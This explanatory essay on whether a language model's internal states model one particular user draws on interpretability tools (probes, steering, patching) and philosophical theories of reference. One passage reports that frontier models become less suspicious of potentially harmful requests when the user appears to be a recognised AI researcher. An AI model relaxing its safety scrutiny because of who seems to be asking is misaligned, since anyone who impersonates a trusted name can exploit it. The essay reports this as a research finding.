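# What makes an internal state a model of one particular individual

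## What a language model can hold about a person, and where

Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, form internal states as they process a conversation, and these states carry information about the person writing. Researchers can read out some of this information, such as the person's age, gender, education and income. Experiments can only partly settle whether any of these states is a model of that particular person, rather than just of a type of person, a topic or a style of writing. The answer also depends on what "a model of someone" means.

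Ana and Bea are both 34-year-old nurses in Leeds. Ana wants blunt answers and is applying for jobs abroad, while Bea wants reassurance and plans to stay. Suppose each asks the same assistant whether to take on more night shifts, and it gives both the same reply, written for a British nurse in her thirties. The assistant then has a group profile, a set of attributes that many people share. The reply may suit both women fairly well, but it draws on nothing that is true of Ana and not of Bea. What more would the assistant need to have a model of Ana?

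Researchers use "user model" for whatever a system represents about the person it is talking to, and a group profile can be a user model. The term "individual model" is narrower and means an internal state about one particular person.

### How the network processes a message

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside these networks, describes how they process text. The network first cuts text into tokens, which may be words or pieces of words (one version of Llama splits "Colosseum" into four). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer then revises in turn. The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation. Ana's opening message therefore becomes a grid of activations, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. Anything the network infers about Ana from her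 messages must appear somewhere in that grid.

Each layer contains two components. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the arithmetic, both components add their output to the running vector and do not replace it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + perceptron output

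A trace of "nurse" from an early layer can therefore survive into much later ones. Attention also lets a position read only from itself and earlier positions. If Ana mentions her job first and her plans to emigrate three messages later, the activations above "nurse" cannot reflect the plans. Only positions after the second remark can combine the two. Researchers looking for the network's state about Ana must choose which token and layer to examine, and what they find may depend on that choice.

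For attention to work, every layer computes three further vectors from each token's activation. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains them by their roles: the query corresponds to what a token needs, the key to what it offers other tokens, and the value to the content it passes on. The network produces one token per run, appends it to the text and runs again, so the software saves the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid computing them afresh. In a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters the cache takes 136 kilobytes per token, and a conversation of twenty turns fills over 100 megabytes, according to Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. They also deleted the cache in six models, recomputed everything from scratch and got exactly the same tokens. So the cache is no private notebook on Ana: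 it saves time, and it contains nothing that the text and the network could not regenerate. (Whether a state that the network can always rebuild may still count as lasting is a separate dispute.)

### Weights, context and memory store

On any single run, the network can draw only on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. The context is the text the network is given. Many products add a memory store outside the network, and software can copy material from this store back into the context. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in humans and machines, uses much the same threefold division.

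If Ana has never published anything and nobody has written about her, the weights contain a good deal about nurses but nothing about her in particular. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, checked where such associations come from in OLMo, a model with public training data. The more often women appeared in an occupation in the training text, the more strongly the model's internal state leaned towards "woman" when a user mentioned that occupation (a correlation of 0.795). If Ana mentions that she is a nurse, that one word is enough to activate the group profile stored in the weights.

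The model has to get any information that distinguishes her from Bea from the context, either from her own messages or from something the software adds to them. The resulting activations and cache belong to the session. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, classes them as short-term memory that need not persist across separate interactions. A memory store can carry information between sessions by saving a line such as "prefers blunt answers, applying for jobs abroad". Such stores are common. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite a figure that ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users by June 2024, and a year later OpenAI extended the memory feature to all past conversations.

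The borders between the three places are not sharp. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, note that researchers disagree on whether a document that a system retrieves counts as external or contextual memory. A stored line about Ana is external until the software pastes it into the prompt, and then it is in the context as well. Context and weights can also work together. Coding tools such as Claude Code place the user's email address in the context, and Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, found that frontier models can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user appears to be a specific AI researcher whom the model recognises. A few characters in the prompt were enough to bring in what the weights held about a named person from training, though Ana's address would not have this effect.

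### Three tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. The simplest kind multiplies the activation by learned numbers and turns the result into a prediction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained probes on 2,500 invented dialogues in which users stated their gender, race and class. In the three largest of their four models, the probes scored above 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then ran the probes on messages that mentioned only a job. In Qwen3 14B, the gender reading closely followed the real share of women in each occupation, with a rank correlation of 0.866. A probe can show that information is present but not that the network uses it, and Barez and colleagues add that a probe's failure does not prove the information is absent. Probes for age, job or gender are also limited for the present question because, however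 good they are, they should give the same readings for Ana and Bea.

A probe may also respond to words rather than to the user. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, tested for this with car brands. Their probe for social class rated a user who wrote "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy, so they compared "I have" a given car with "George told me his friend has" the same car, for brands from Kia to Rolls-Royce. A probe that only detected words for expensive things would respond to both sentences. They took the comparison as evidence for a user model over simple word association. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti built a similar safeguard into their training data, where a poor user might mention a rich neighbour.

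Steering changes a model's activations without changing the input text. Researchers take a direction *v*, often the difference between the average activations for two kinds of user, and add a multiple of it to an activation *h*, giving *h* + *αv*. Viégas and Wattenberg asked a chatbot how to get from Boston to Hawaii. With its internal state for the user's class at "middle", the chatbot mentioned direct flights. When they forced that state to "low", it said there were no direct flights. This showed that the class state affected what the user was told, which a probe could not have established.

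Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, developed a more effective way to steer a model's answers about the user. One copy of a network read a conversation. A second copy received only multiple-choice questions about the user and a vector of 128 numbers derived from the first copy. The vector had to carry enough information for the second copy to give the same answers as the first. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B through this vector, 78% of its answers about the user flipped to the chosen value, against 21% for steering on the raw activations and 13% for a random push. But answers about the twelve attributes they had not targeted flipped too, 37% of the time on average. An attempt to change only the model's estimate of Ana's wish for bluntness could well change its estimate of her age or education as well. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation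 Steering* (2026), which covers 67 behaviours in three models, also reports widespread side effects. Strong steering can make the output deteriorate, which *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes to activations leaving the region that training covered. Steering can show that a direction is able to change the output, but not that the network relies on that direction when nobody interferes.

Patching copies an activation from one run into another. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel run. If the answer changes to Paris, that activation was enough, in that setting, to produce the difference between the two answers. The same method can be applied to a model's impressions of users. *What gives you away*,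 a forum post on how models form these impressions, tested small edits to messages and found, for instance, that typos lowered a model's estimate of the writer's education in 8% of cases. It then patched activations between the two versions of a message, layer by layer, to trace the effect of an edit through the model. For Ana, one would patch between two conversations that differ only in whether she asks for bluntness or comfort.

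A null result from patching is weak evidence, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. A positive result also needs care, because the effect measured for one component partly depends on the state of the others, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows.

The information a probe can read from a model's activations may differ from the information the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truthfulness in a Gemma model by splitting the activations into many small features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the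 reverse mismatch in image networks that count objects, where patching some middle-layer activations changed the count although probes could read little from them. Neither experiment concerned users, but both give reason to distrust a claim about Ana that rests on a probe alone.

### Four criteria

Four criteria recur when people ask what would make information about a user a model of one individual. Each can be met or not, independently of the others.

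| Criterion | It holds for Ana if | It fails for Ana if |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity: the state carries information about this person beyond their group profile. | The state differs between Ana and Bea in ways that match their different wishes and plans. | Bea's state could replace Ana's with no loss. |
| Persistence: the state, or its content, lasts across turns or conversations. | Twenty messages later, or next week, the assistant still has her plans to work with. | Ana has to explain herself again each time. |
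| Updating: the state changes in the right direction and amount when new evidence about the person arrives. | Ana turns down one foreign job, and the estimate that she will emigrate falls somewhat. | The estimate does not move, or that one refusal sends it to zero. |
| Causal use: the system relies on the state to predict the person or to act toward them. | Altering the state alters the forecast of her next move, or the advice she gets. | A probe can read her plans, but they make no difference to any forecast or reply. |

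A group profile can pass some of these tests. The gender, race and class representations that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found barely faded over five or more turns, and intervening on them changed the models' guesses about the user's first name and the country the user's parents came from. These representations show some persistence and at least a capacity for causal use, but they would still be the same for Ana and Bea. A state can therefore pass several tests without being a model of an individual if specificity is not one of them. It is less clear whether specificity alone is enough.

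### Accurate about Ana, or about Ana

A state can be accurate about a person without being about that person, so accuracy is not a fifth criterion. Suppose the word "nurse" produces a state that leans towards "woman, modest income". Both are true of Ana, who typed the word, and of Bea, who is also a nurse. The state would have been the same if any other nurse had typed it. A system that guesses "woman" for every nurse will be right most of the time without picking up anything specific to the nurse it is talking to.

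A state can also be about a particular person and represent her wrongly. Ana types in a hurry, with no capitals and a few mistakes, and the assistant's state comes to represent her as someone who left school at sixteen, though she has a nursing degree. The error arose from her messages, it affects how the assistant addresses her, and her next message could correct it. It is natural to call this a mistake about Ana, and a state can only be mistaken about her if it is about her.

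Experiments need to distinguish how a model represents a user from the facts about that user. Holmov and colleagues want to measure the representation, so they score their method against the model's own answers about the user, not against the facts. A high score means that they have read the model correctly, though its answers may still be wrong. If they scored the method against the facts, it could do well from base rates alone, without reading the model correctly.

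If accuracy does not make a state be about Ana, there are four main proposals for what does. On the descriptive view, the state is about her because she alone fits the description. On the causal view, it is about her because the information comes from her. On the functional view, it is about her because the system uses it as a model of her. On the graded view, being about her is a matter of degree.

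## The descriptive view: a model of someone is a description that only they fit

Researchers can read a description from an activation, such as a nurse in her thirties in Leeds who wants blunt answers, but no separate label identifies the person described. On the descriptive view, this content alone determines whom the state is about. The state is a model of Ana if the description is true of her and nobody else, but if it is equally true of Bea, the state is a model of neither woman.

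There is a good case for this view. If the content fits both women equally well, nothing inside the state favours Ana, and it is hard to see what could make the state hers. Kripke's 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*, became the best-known attack on the view, but even there he admits that it looks as if it has to be right on this point. The view also explains why a group profile is not a model of an individual, since too many people fit it. Researchers can apply the view by decoding the content and counting the people who fit it. It also allows for models of people a system has never dealt with. A detective's profile of an unknown burglar is about whoever broke in, even if the detective never meets that person.

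### From Russell to the weighted vote

The idea goes back to Bertrand Russell's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* (1911), which separates things we are directly aware of, such as colours and sounds, from things we know only as "the so-and-so". We know something by description when we know that exactly one object has a certain property. Russell thought we know other people only in this way, and that most ordinary names stand in for descriptions. Someone who never met Bismarck may think of him as the first Chancellor of the German Empire, while a friend would have had his face or voice in mind. They can still talk about the same man, because both descriptions fit him. Similarly, two assistants could hold quite different states and each have a model of Ana. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Propositions*, such a state is about her indirectly,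 because she meets a condition.

A single description is brittle, since one error ruins it. Later theorists, among them Peter Strawson and John Searle, replaced it with a cluster of descriptions, which Kripke reconstructs as a vote. Take everything a speaker believes about the bearer of a name, and give each property *i* a weight *wᵢ*. Then score every candidate *y*:

score(*y*) = *w₁f₁*(*y*) + *w₂f₂*(*y*) + …

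Here *fᵢ*(*y*) is 1 if *y* has property *i* and 0 if not. If exactly one candidate scores high enough, the name refers to that candidate; otherwise it refers to nothing. Kripke compares the properties to shareholders in a company, some of whom hold more stock than others and some of whom have no vote.

### How much description it takes

A fact true of a share *p* of all people carries −log₂ *p* bits of information about who someone is, as the digital-rights group EFF explains. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so it takes about 33 bits (log₂ of 8.3 billion) to single out one person among the roughly 8.3 billion alive.

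The thirteen attributes that Holmov and colleagues asked their models about range from gender and income to emotional state and preferred kind of evidence. They have 3, 6, 2, 5, 3, 2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 6 and 4 possible values, which gives 2,799,360 possible profiles, or 21.4 bits. If humanity were spread evenly over these profiles, each would fit about 3,000 people, so even a complete and correct profile would not single out Ana.

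The 21.4 bits is also a maximum, which a profile reaches only if each attribute's values are equally common and the attributes are independent. Llama-3.1-8B judged 94% of the users in the study's conversations to be university-educated. At that rate, the answer "university" carries only 0.09 bits, and the education question yields an average of 0.33 bits instead of 1. Overlap between attributes reduces the total more. In EFF's example, a birthday carries 8.51 bits and a star sign 3.58, but someone who knows the birthday learns nothing from the star sign, because the information a fact adds depends on how probable it is given the facts already known.

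Something similar may affect the thirteen attributes. The steering directions for four of them (the user's intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and style of interaction) nearly coincided in all three models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction. Those four attributes have 24 possible combinations. If together they only distinguished two kinds of user, the whole profile would shrink to 233,280 cells, with about 36,000 people in each.

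Unusual facts do far better. Cook (2017) estimates that one adult in 2,000 is taller than 6 feet 5 inches, which makes that fact worth 11 bits, about half as much as the whole profile. It would cut an average cell from 3,000 people to one or two. Living in the ZIP code 40203 in Louisville, which had 452 residents when EFF did its sums, is worth 23.81 bits, more than all thirteen attributes together. (This is also why a few dull facts can re-identify people: Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, sex and birth date single out 87% of Americans.)

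Suppose 200 nurses aged 34 live in Leeds. Ana's age, job and city then carry about 25 bits of identifying information. If half of those nurses want blunt answers and one in twenty is applying for jobs abroad, about five match Ana on both, and one more unusual fact would probably leave only her. An ordinary conversation could easily reveal all of this, so an assistant that gets its facts right could meet the descriptive standard.

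### When the description fits someone else

In *Individuals* (1959), Strawson asked what would happen if some distant region of the universe duplicated ours. However long a description of Ana is, it would also fit her double there. Thirty-three bits are enough to single her out only because the count is limited to people on this planet. Strawson's remedy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, was to relate the thing described to something the speaker currently perceives. *Transcendental response* (2022), a lecture handout on Strawson, illustrates this with Mahler. "The Austrian composer who died in 1911" could have a double on Jupiter, but "the author of that music now playing" cannot pick out the double, because the music is playing here. The link may be slight, since Strawson, as quoted in Bayne's *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound* (2005), allows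 that it may run only "through the occasion and method of our learning".

Duplicates can easily arise with a language model. If Ana and Bea open their conversations with the same words and the same settings, the network forms the same state twice. Nothing in the content can make one state Ana's and the other Bea's. If there is a difference, it lies in which conversation each state belongs to. A link through the conversation does not depend on the network's beliefs about its user being true, so it can hold even when most of them are wrong.

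Kripke objects that people can refer to someone even when their beliefs about that person are wrong. The only thing many people have heard about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. On the description theory, these people are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thinks this is plainly false, and that they are talking about Gödel but are mistaken about him. He adds a case he believed to be real. Many people know Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms that Dedekind found first, but they do not mean Dedekind when they say "Peano".

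An assistant could easily end up in the same position. Suppose Ana mentions her neighbour's greyhounds, writes politely and complains about the cost of moving. The assistant concludes that Ana keeps greyhounds, wants reassurance and plans to stay in Leeds. Only one 34-year-old nurse, Bea, happens to fit all of this. On the descriptive view, the assistant now has an excellent model of Bea, who took no part in the conversation. Most people would call it a bad model of Ana, and a researcher checking its accuracy would compare it with the facts about Ana.

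Wrong beliefs may also fit nobody. Kripke gives the example of the prophet Jonah, who biblical scholars think existed, although they regard almost everything in the book about him as legend. If no one fits the assistant's description, then on the descriptive view there is no one the assistant is wrong about. This would happen often. If a network gets each of the thirteen attributes right four times in five, independently, it will get all thirteen right for about one user in eighteen. On a strict version of the view, it has no correct description of the other seventeen, and so no model of them.

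Kripke also argues that people can refer to someone they can barely describe. A man in the street who knows only that Feynman is "a physicist or something" can still use the name to talk about Feynman. If that holds for internal states too, a profile that describes only a group could still be about Ana, and specificity would not even be necessary. A defender of the descriptive view may fairly reply that the cases differ, because the man got the name "Feynman" through a chain of other speakers, and a network encountering Ana for the first time usually has no such chain.

 

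Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and definite descriptions*, raised a different objection by distinguishing two uses of a description. In the attributive use, a detective who says "the burglar is left-handed" means whoever broke in. In the referential use, a party guest who says "the man drinking champagne looks unwell" means a particular man across the room, and the others will understand even if his glass holds water. Donnellan argued that Russell's theory had no place for the referential use. Kripke doubted that the distinction was one of meaning, and noted that the guest would stop using the phrase on learning about the water.

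Either way, someone can mean the right person while describing them falsely. If the assistant wrongly writes to Ana "since you left school at sixteen", it has still addressed Ana, and she can object. But the guest succeeds because he can see the man, so something other than the description fixes whom he means. In the assistant's case, the word "you" and the delivery of the reply to Ana's screen may fix whom it means. They make the reply about her, but that does not yet show that the internal state behind the reply is about her.

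### Adding "the person I am now talking to"

A defender can answer that these objections work only against descriptions made up of general qualities, and can add "the person I am now talking to" to the description. Only Ana fits that, not her double in a distant region or Bea, whether or not Bea has greyhounds. This follows Russell, who held that a description we know to apply must at some point refer to a particular thing with which we are acquainted. His example of a purely general description, "the most long-lived of men", must fit somebody, but it gives us no way to learn anything further about that person. Even Kripke allows that the case of being introduced to a stranger can be forced to fit the descriptive view, with the description "the guy I'm just meeting now".

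Networks may well represent something like a description that only one person fits. Viégas and Wattenberg's comparison of car owners suggests that a model can distinguish the user from other people in the text.

As a condition on people, "the person I am now talking to" provides the full 33 bits because only one person meets it, but as part of a state's content it provides none because it is the same in every conversation. A stranger given Ana's activation, fully decoded, and a list of everyone alive could shorten the list using "nurse" and "Leeds". The stranger could not shorten it using "the person I am now talking to" without also knowing which conversation the activation came from. The added phrase therefore picks out Ana only with the help of where the state occurs, so the defender has given up the claim that content alone determines who is being modelled.

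The defender must also explain what makes Ana the person the network is talking to. Answering "the person its state is about" would be circular, and Kripke rules out circular answers. The natural answer is that her typing produced the text, which is a causal relation. Robert Nozick pointed out to Kripke that a description theorist can always defend the theory this way, because whatever relation ties a name to its bearer, "the thing that stands in that relation" describes the bearer uniquely. Kripke replied that this would be a completely different sort of description from the ones Russell and his successors had in mind. That seems right, so this defense does little to support their theory.

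The other defence keeps to general qualities and relies on the weighted vote to tolerate mistakes. Suppose the thirteen attributes have equal weight and a person needs to match only ten of them. Each profile then covers 4,022 cells containing about 12 million people, and its 21.4 bits fall to 9.4. Tolerating more errors would admit even more people. Unequal weights help if the network gets the heaviest properties right, but Kripke's Schmidt example can be rebuilt with whichever properties those are. The safest choice is to put all the weight on being the person in the conversation. The other properties then have no say in whom the state is about, and the state works like a mental file, a store of information that a thinker treats as being about one object whether or not the information is true of it.

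Neither defence quite amounts to the causal view. Suppose Ana pastes in a message from Bea without saying who wrote it, and the assistant assumes Ana did. It forms a state that represents the user as wanting reassurance and planning to stay in Leeds. By the amended description, this state is about Ana, since she is the one in the conversation, and most of it is false. If what matters is who the information came from, the state is at least as plausibly about Bea, and it is accurate.

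## The causal view: a model of someone is a record that comes from them

When Ana pastes in Bea's message, the assistant forms a state that fits Bea, though the conversation is Ana's. On the causal view, we find out whom the state is about by tracing where its information came from. A state is a model of Ana if it holds information that comes from Ana and the system groups that information as being about one person. The model may hold very little information, and much of it may be false.

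Similarly, a blurred photograph of Ana is still a photograph of Ana, even if the blur looks more like Bea. Gareth Evans uses this comparison in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) to explain that what a piece of information is *of* depends on the object that produced it, even if the information misrepresents that object badly. In Tyler Burge's "Belief De Re" (1977), someone sees a man approaching through swirling fog and believes that the man is wearing a red cap. The observer could not describe the man well enough to single him out, but the belief is about him because he is the one the observer sees. Likewise, the assistant that wrongly attributes greyhounds to Ana has a bad model of Ana rather than a model of Bea.

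Origin alone is not enough. A spam filter that adds the words of Ana's message to its running totals holds information from her, but it mixes that information with information from millions of other people and keeps none of it together as hers. The view therefore has a second condition, which its defenders usually explain in terms of mental files.

### The life of a mental file

*Mental Files and Singular Thought*, an introduction to the debate, traces interest in mental files to Paul Grice in 1969 and John Perry in 1980. François Recanati's book *Mental Files* (2012) gave the idea its best-known form. In *Empty singular terms in the mental-file framework*, Recanati bases each file on an acquaintance relation, which is any relation that lets a thinker gain information from an object. Perception is the standard example. The file stores the information and refers to whatever object the thinker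 is related to in this way. Thoughts that involve such a file are singular thoughts. Leonardi's 2013 review of the book, also titled *Mental Files*, says that these thoughts refer to what they gain information from.

Suppose a recruiter in Toronto gets an email from Ana and opens a mental file on her, containing only that she is a nurse and writes bluntly. Later emails add her age and city, and he mistakenly adds that she speaks French. A week later he chats with Ana at a conference, but she doesn't give her name, and he opens a second file. Until he realises who she is, he can think the applicant unsuitable and the woman at the conference ideal without contradicting himself. In *Conversation with François Recanati* (Belleri and Palmira 2014), Recanati says this happens in "Frege cases", where someone has two files on one object without knowing it.

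When the woman mentions her application, the recruiter judges that she and the applicant are the same person. He can then merge the two files into one, or keep both and link them so that information passes between them. Recanati's book distinguishes the two operations. The difference matters if the judgment was wrong, because the recruiter can easily remove a link, but to split a merged file he has to work out who each item came from, which he may no longer remember.

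Until he has done that, the mixed file is about the dominant source of its information, according to Evans's "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973). In Evans's example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves a Scottish village. Some fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the few villagers old enough to remember Turnip mistake the hermit for him. Evans holds that when they say Turnip is coming for his coffee, they say something false about the man who left. But once they have died, and the younger villagers know the name only in connection with the hermit, it can become the hermit's name. Dominance depends on more than the amount of information, since a little information from across a whole life can outweigh a lot of detail about one episode.

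By this rule, if Ana pastes in one message from Bea and writes twenty of her own, the assistant has a partly false model of Ana. If Ana pastes in Bea's message and writes nothing herself, the assistant's state is a model of Bea, its only source, even though the assistant will reply to Ana.

A language model would also have to split files differently from the recruiter. If Ana later explains that Bea wrote the message, the activations at Bea's words don't change, because attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones. The model can split the file only at later positions, and the mistaken state remains available for the rest of the conversation. If the software has meanwhile saved "wants reassurance" to a memory store, that line must also be found and deleted.

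### Does a file require contact?

The recruiter has had contact with Ana, so most file theorists would agree that he can have singular thoughts about her. They disagree about people and things a thinker has had no contact with.

Evans set the strictest requirements. Besides a flow of information, he required that thinkers know which object they are thinking about, that is, be able to tell it apart from all others. They could do this by perceiving it, being able to recognise it, or knowing something true of it alone. He imagined someone who once saw two indistinguishable steel balls circling the same point and now has the same beliefs about both. Information reached this person from each ball, but Evans thought it intuitive that the person cannot now think about just one of them.

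Recanati requires the channel of information but lets a thinker open a file before the channel exists. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier inferred the existence of another planet from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. In 1859 he inferred another planet inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called it Vulcan, but it does not exist. On Recanati's account, a file can be ready for use in both cases, but a thinker whose file has no object fails to have a singular thought. In *Mental Files*, a set of replies, Recanati (2013) addresses Coliva and Belleri's objection that this still leaves out too much, since people also think about fictional things, with which nobody is acquainted.

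Robin Jeshion argued in a series of papers, the best known from 2010, that singular thought depends on the file's role in the thinker's mind and does not require acquaintance. She also rejected the opposite extreme, that people can have a singular thought about anything they care to name. David Kaplan's example was "Newman 1", a name for the first child born in the twenty-second century. Jeshion held that people open a file on someone only if that individual is significant to their plans, interests or feelings. One difficulty is that people seem able to think about a particular pebble that doesn't matter to them at all. Sawyer (2012) replied in *Cognitivism* that a broader acquaintance theory can handle Jeshion's cases if it counts contact through the traces an object leaves. By that standard, Le Verrier was already in contact with Neptune, because its pull was disturbing Uranus.

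The assistant may meet the acquaintance condition more easily than the significance condition, since every message Ana sends changes the network's activations. It is less clear that anything is significant to a network. If relevance to the current task is enough, Ana is significant once she asks for advice. But if significance requires the network to have feelings or plans of its own, it may have no files on anyone.

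Hawthorne and Manley (2012), in *The Reference Book*, defend a position they call liberalism, which rejects any general requirement of acquaintance. Defenders of the requirement often point to the difference between believing that there are spies and believing of a certain person that she is a spy. Hawthorne and Manley accept this difference but argue that acquaintance is not needed to explain it. If they are right, Ana's messages may still be enough to make a state about her, but a state could also come to be about her in other ways.

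In *Against the Mental-files Conception of Singular Thought*, Goodman objects to identifying files with singular thought. The detective's profile of an unknown burglar suggests why the two may be different. The detective can add facts to the profile, correct them and merge it with a profile from another case, just as with a file, but everything in it is about "whoever broke in". Finding machinery in a network that gathers facts about one person would therefore not be enough to show whether the network represents that person through a causal link or a description. In a later survey, *Mental Files*, Goodman adds that many people still find it unclear how to interpret the comparison with files.

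### Files in vision, face recognition and single neurons

Psychologists have found structures in people that behave in some of the ways the file theory describes. In *The Reviewing of Object Files* (1992), Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs briefly showed people letters inside separate shapes. The letters vanished, the empty shapes moved, and then a single letter appeared in one of them for the viewer to name. People named it slightly faster if it had first appeared in that same shape than if it had appeared in another, although they had seen both letters beforehand. The researchers concluded that the visual system opens a temporary file for each object and keeps it by tracking the object through space, so the object's features can change without requiring a new file. For example, onlookers who take Superman for a bird and then for a plane are correcting the same file.

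Research on face recognition produced a longer-lasting counterpart. In *Understanding Face Recognition* (1986), Vicki Bruce and Andrew Young proposed that the mind has a person identity node for each familiar person, which the person's face, voice or written name can activate. The node gives access to facts about the person, and the name comes last. This order fits a diary study that Young had published with Dennis Hay and Andrew Ellis the year before, in which volunteers recorded 1,008 everyday difficulties in recognising people. On 190 occasions they knew a fair amount about someone but could not recall the name. They never reported recalling the name while knowing nothing else about the person.

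When Mike Burton, Bruce and Robert Johnston turned the theory into a computer model in 1990, they gave the identity nodes no content and put the facts in separate units. A single unit for "nurse" connects to the node of every nurse in the system. Ana and Bea would share most of their facts but each have their own node, which is close to what the causal view requires. The shared units contain the group profile, and the node indicates which person the facts are about.

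Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues found individual neurons with some of this behaviour in *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2005). They recorded from eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They showed each patient many pictures to find which ones a neuron responded to, then tested that neuron with varied pictures of the same people and things. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to Berry in her Catwoman mask and to the letters of her name, but not to other women dressed as Catwoman. Of the 132 recording sites that responded to at least one picture, 51 responded in this invariant way to a particular person, place, animal or object.

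Calling a cell a "Halle Berry neuron" goes further than this, because nobody can show a patient every possible picture. One site that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who acted with her in *Friends*. A perfect double of Berry would presumably set off the Berry neuron too. Selective firing therefore does not show which of the two views is right. The neuron might be about Berry because only she sets it off, or because seeing and reading about her made it respond as it does.

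### Whether a language model can stand in the right relation

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) suggests that language models may be able to refer to people they have never seen, because the text they are trained on has a history that connects names to people. This is a reply to sceptics who argue that strings of symbols alone cannot connect a word to a thing. In the paper's example, Luke, like the people in Kripke's cases, has only a false belief about Peano, that he proved arithmetic incomplete. If Luke texts this to a friend, he still says something about Peano, but if ants happen to trace the same sentence in sand, they say nothing. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model trained on that community's texts may share this connection, though the paper does not claim to settle whether the model belongs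 to the community.

Much of the dispute is about intention. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as before. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models have no such intentions, so their words have no meaning. Part of their case is that "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. That is true of a token's initial vector, but later layers revise it based on the preceding words, so the argument does not apply to activations in general. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, grants that models have no intentions but argues that their design serves the same purpose, since training makes them use names as their training texts do. Ostertag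 (2025) agrees that model-generated names would refer if reference didn't require an attitude of deference to the community, but calls this "a big if".

Invented names are harder for an account based on inheritance to explain. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for the person and state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", a pamphleteer who sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, apparently meaning Robespierre. The training texts presumably contain no such use of the name. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that the model has intentions of its own. Another possibility is that an internal state links the name to Robespierre, which researchers could test by patching. If a state for Robespierre was in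 place before the first fact and drove the choice of facts, the name has a causal link to him through that state. If the model only produced facts that happened to fit him, the link is descriptive.

All of this mainly concerns words, and what a word refers to may reveal little about the system that produced it. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue that chatbot text is meaningful, but they treat being meaningful as "a low bar" that requires no mind or intentions.

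Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, come closer to the question of internal states. They apply mental files to an AI system that makes a judgment about a woman called Lucie. On their view, the judgment is about Lucie because she is the source of the information the system has gathered, even if the information doesn't fit her. They use Evans's notion of a dominant source to decide whom a file is about when it combines information from several people. They also think that the usual externalist theories, on which reference depends on facts outside the thinker, are modeled too closely on human beings and need adjusting before they apply to machines. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard versions may already apply to machines as they are.

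Ana is in some ways an easier case than Peano, because the model's information about her doesn't have to pass through generations of other speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen describe Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber where a text screen is his only connection to the world. They expect most people to accept that his words refer to things outside the chamber. Izzy could presumably also think about the person whose messages appear on his screen. If Ana also mentions her sister Carla, then on Koch's account the assistant can inherit the name from Ana, although he notes that reference acquired this way normally lasts only for that chat.

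Some philosophers require more than a channel for an internal state to refer to something. According to Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions. The state must stand in the right causal and informational relation to the thing, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. A state produced by Ana's typing meets the first condition. Training may well satisfy the second, because tracking a writer's traits helps a model predict the writer's next words. No training run selected a state for tracking Ana, but the condition doesn't require that. A thermometer has the general function of indicating the temperature around it, so today it indicates today's temperature. In the same way, a state with the general function of tracking whoever is writing would track Ana while she is writing.

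### Two users who type the same words

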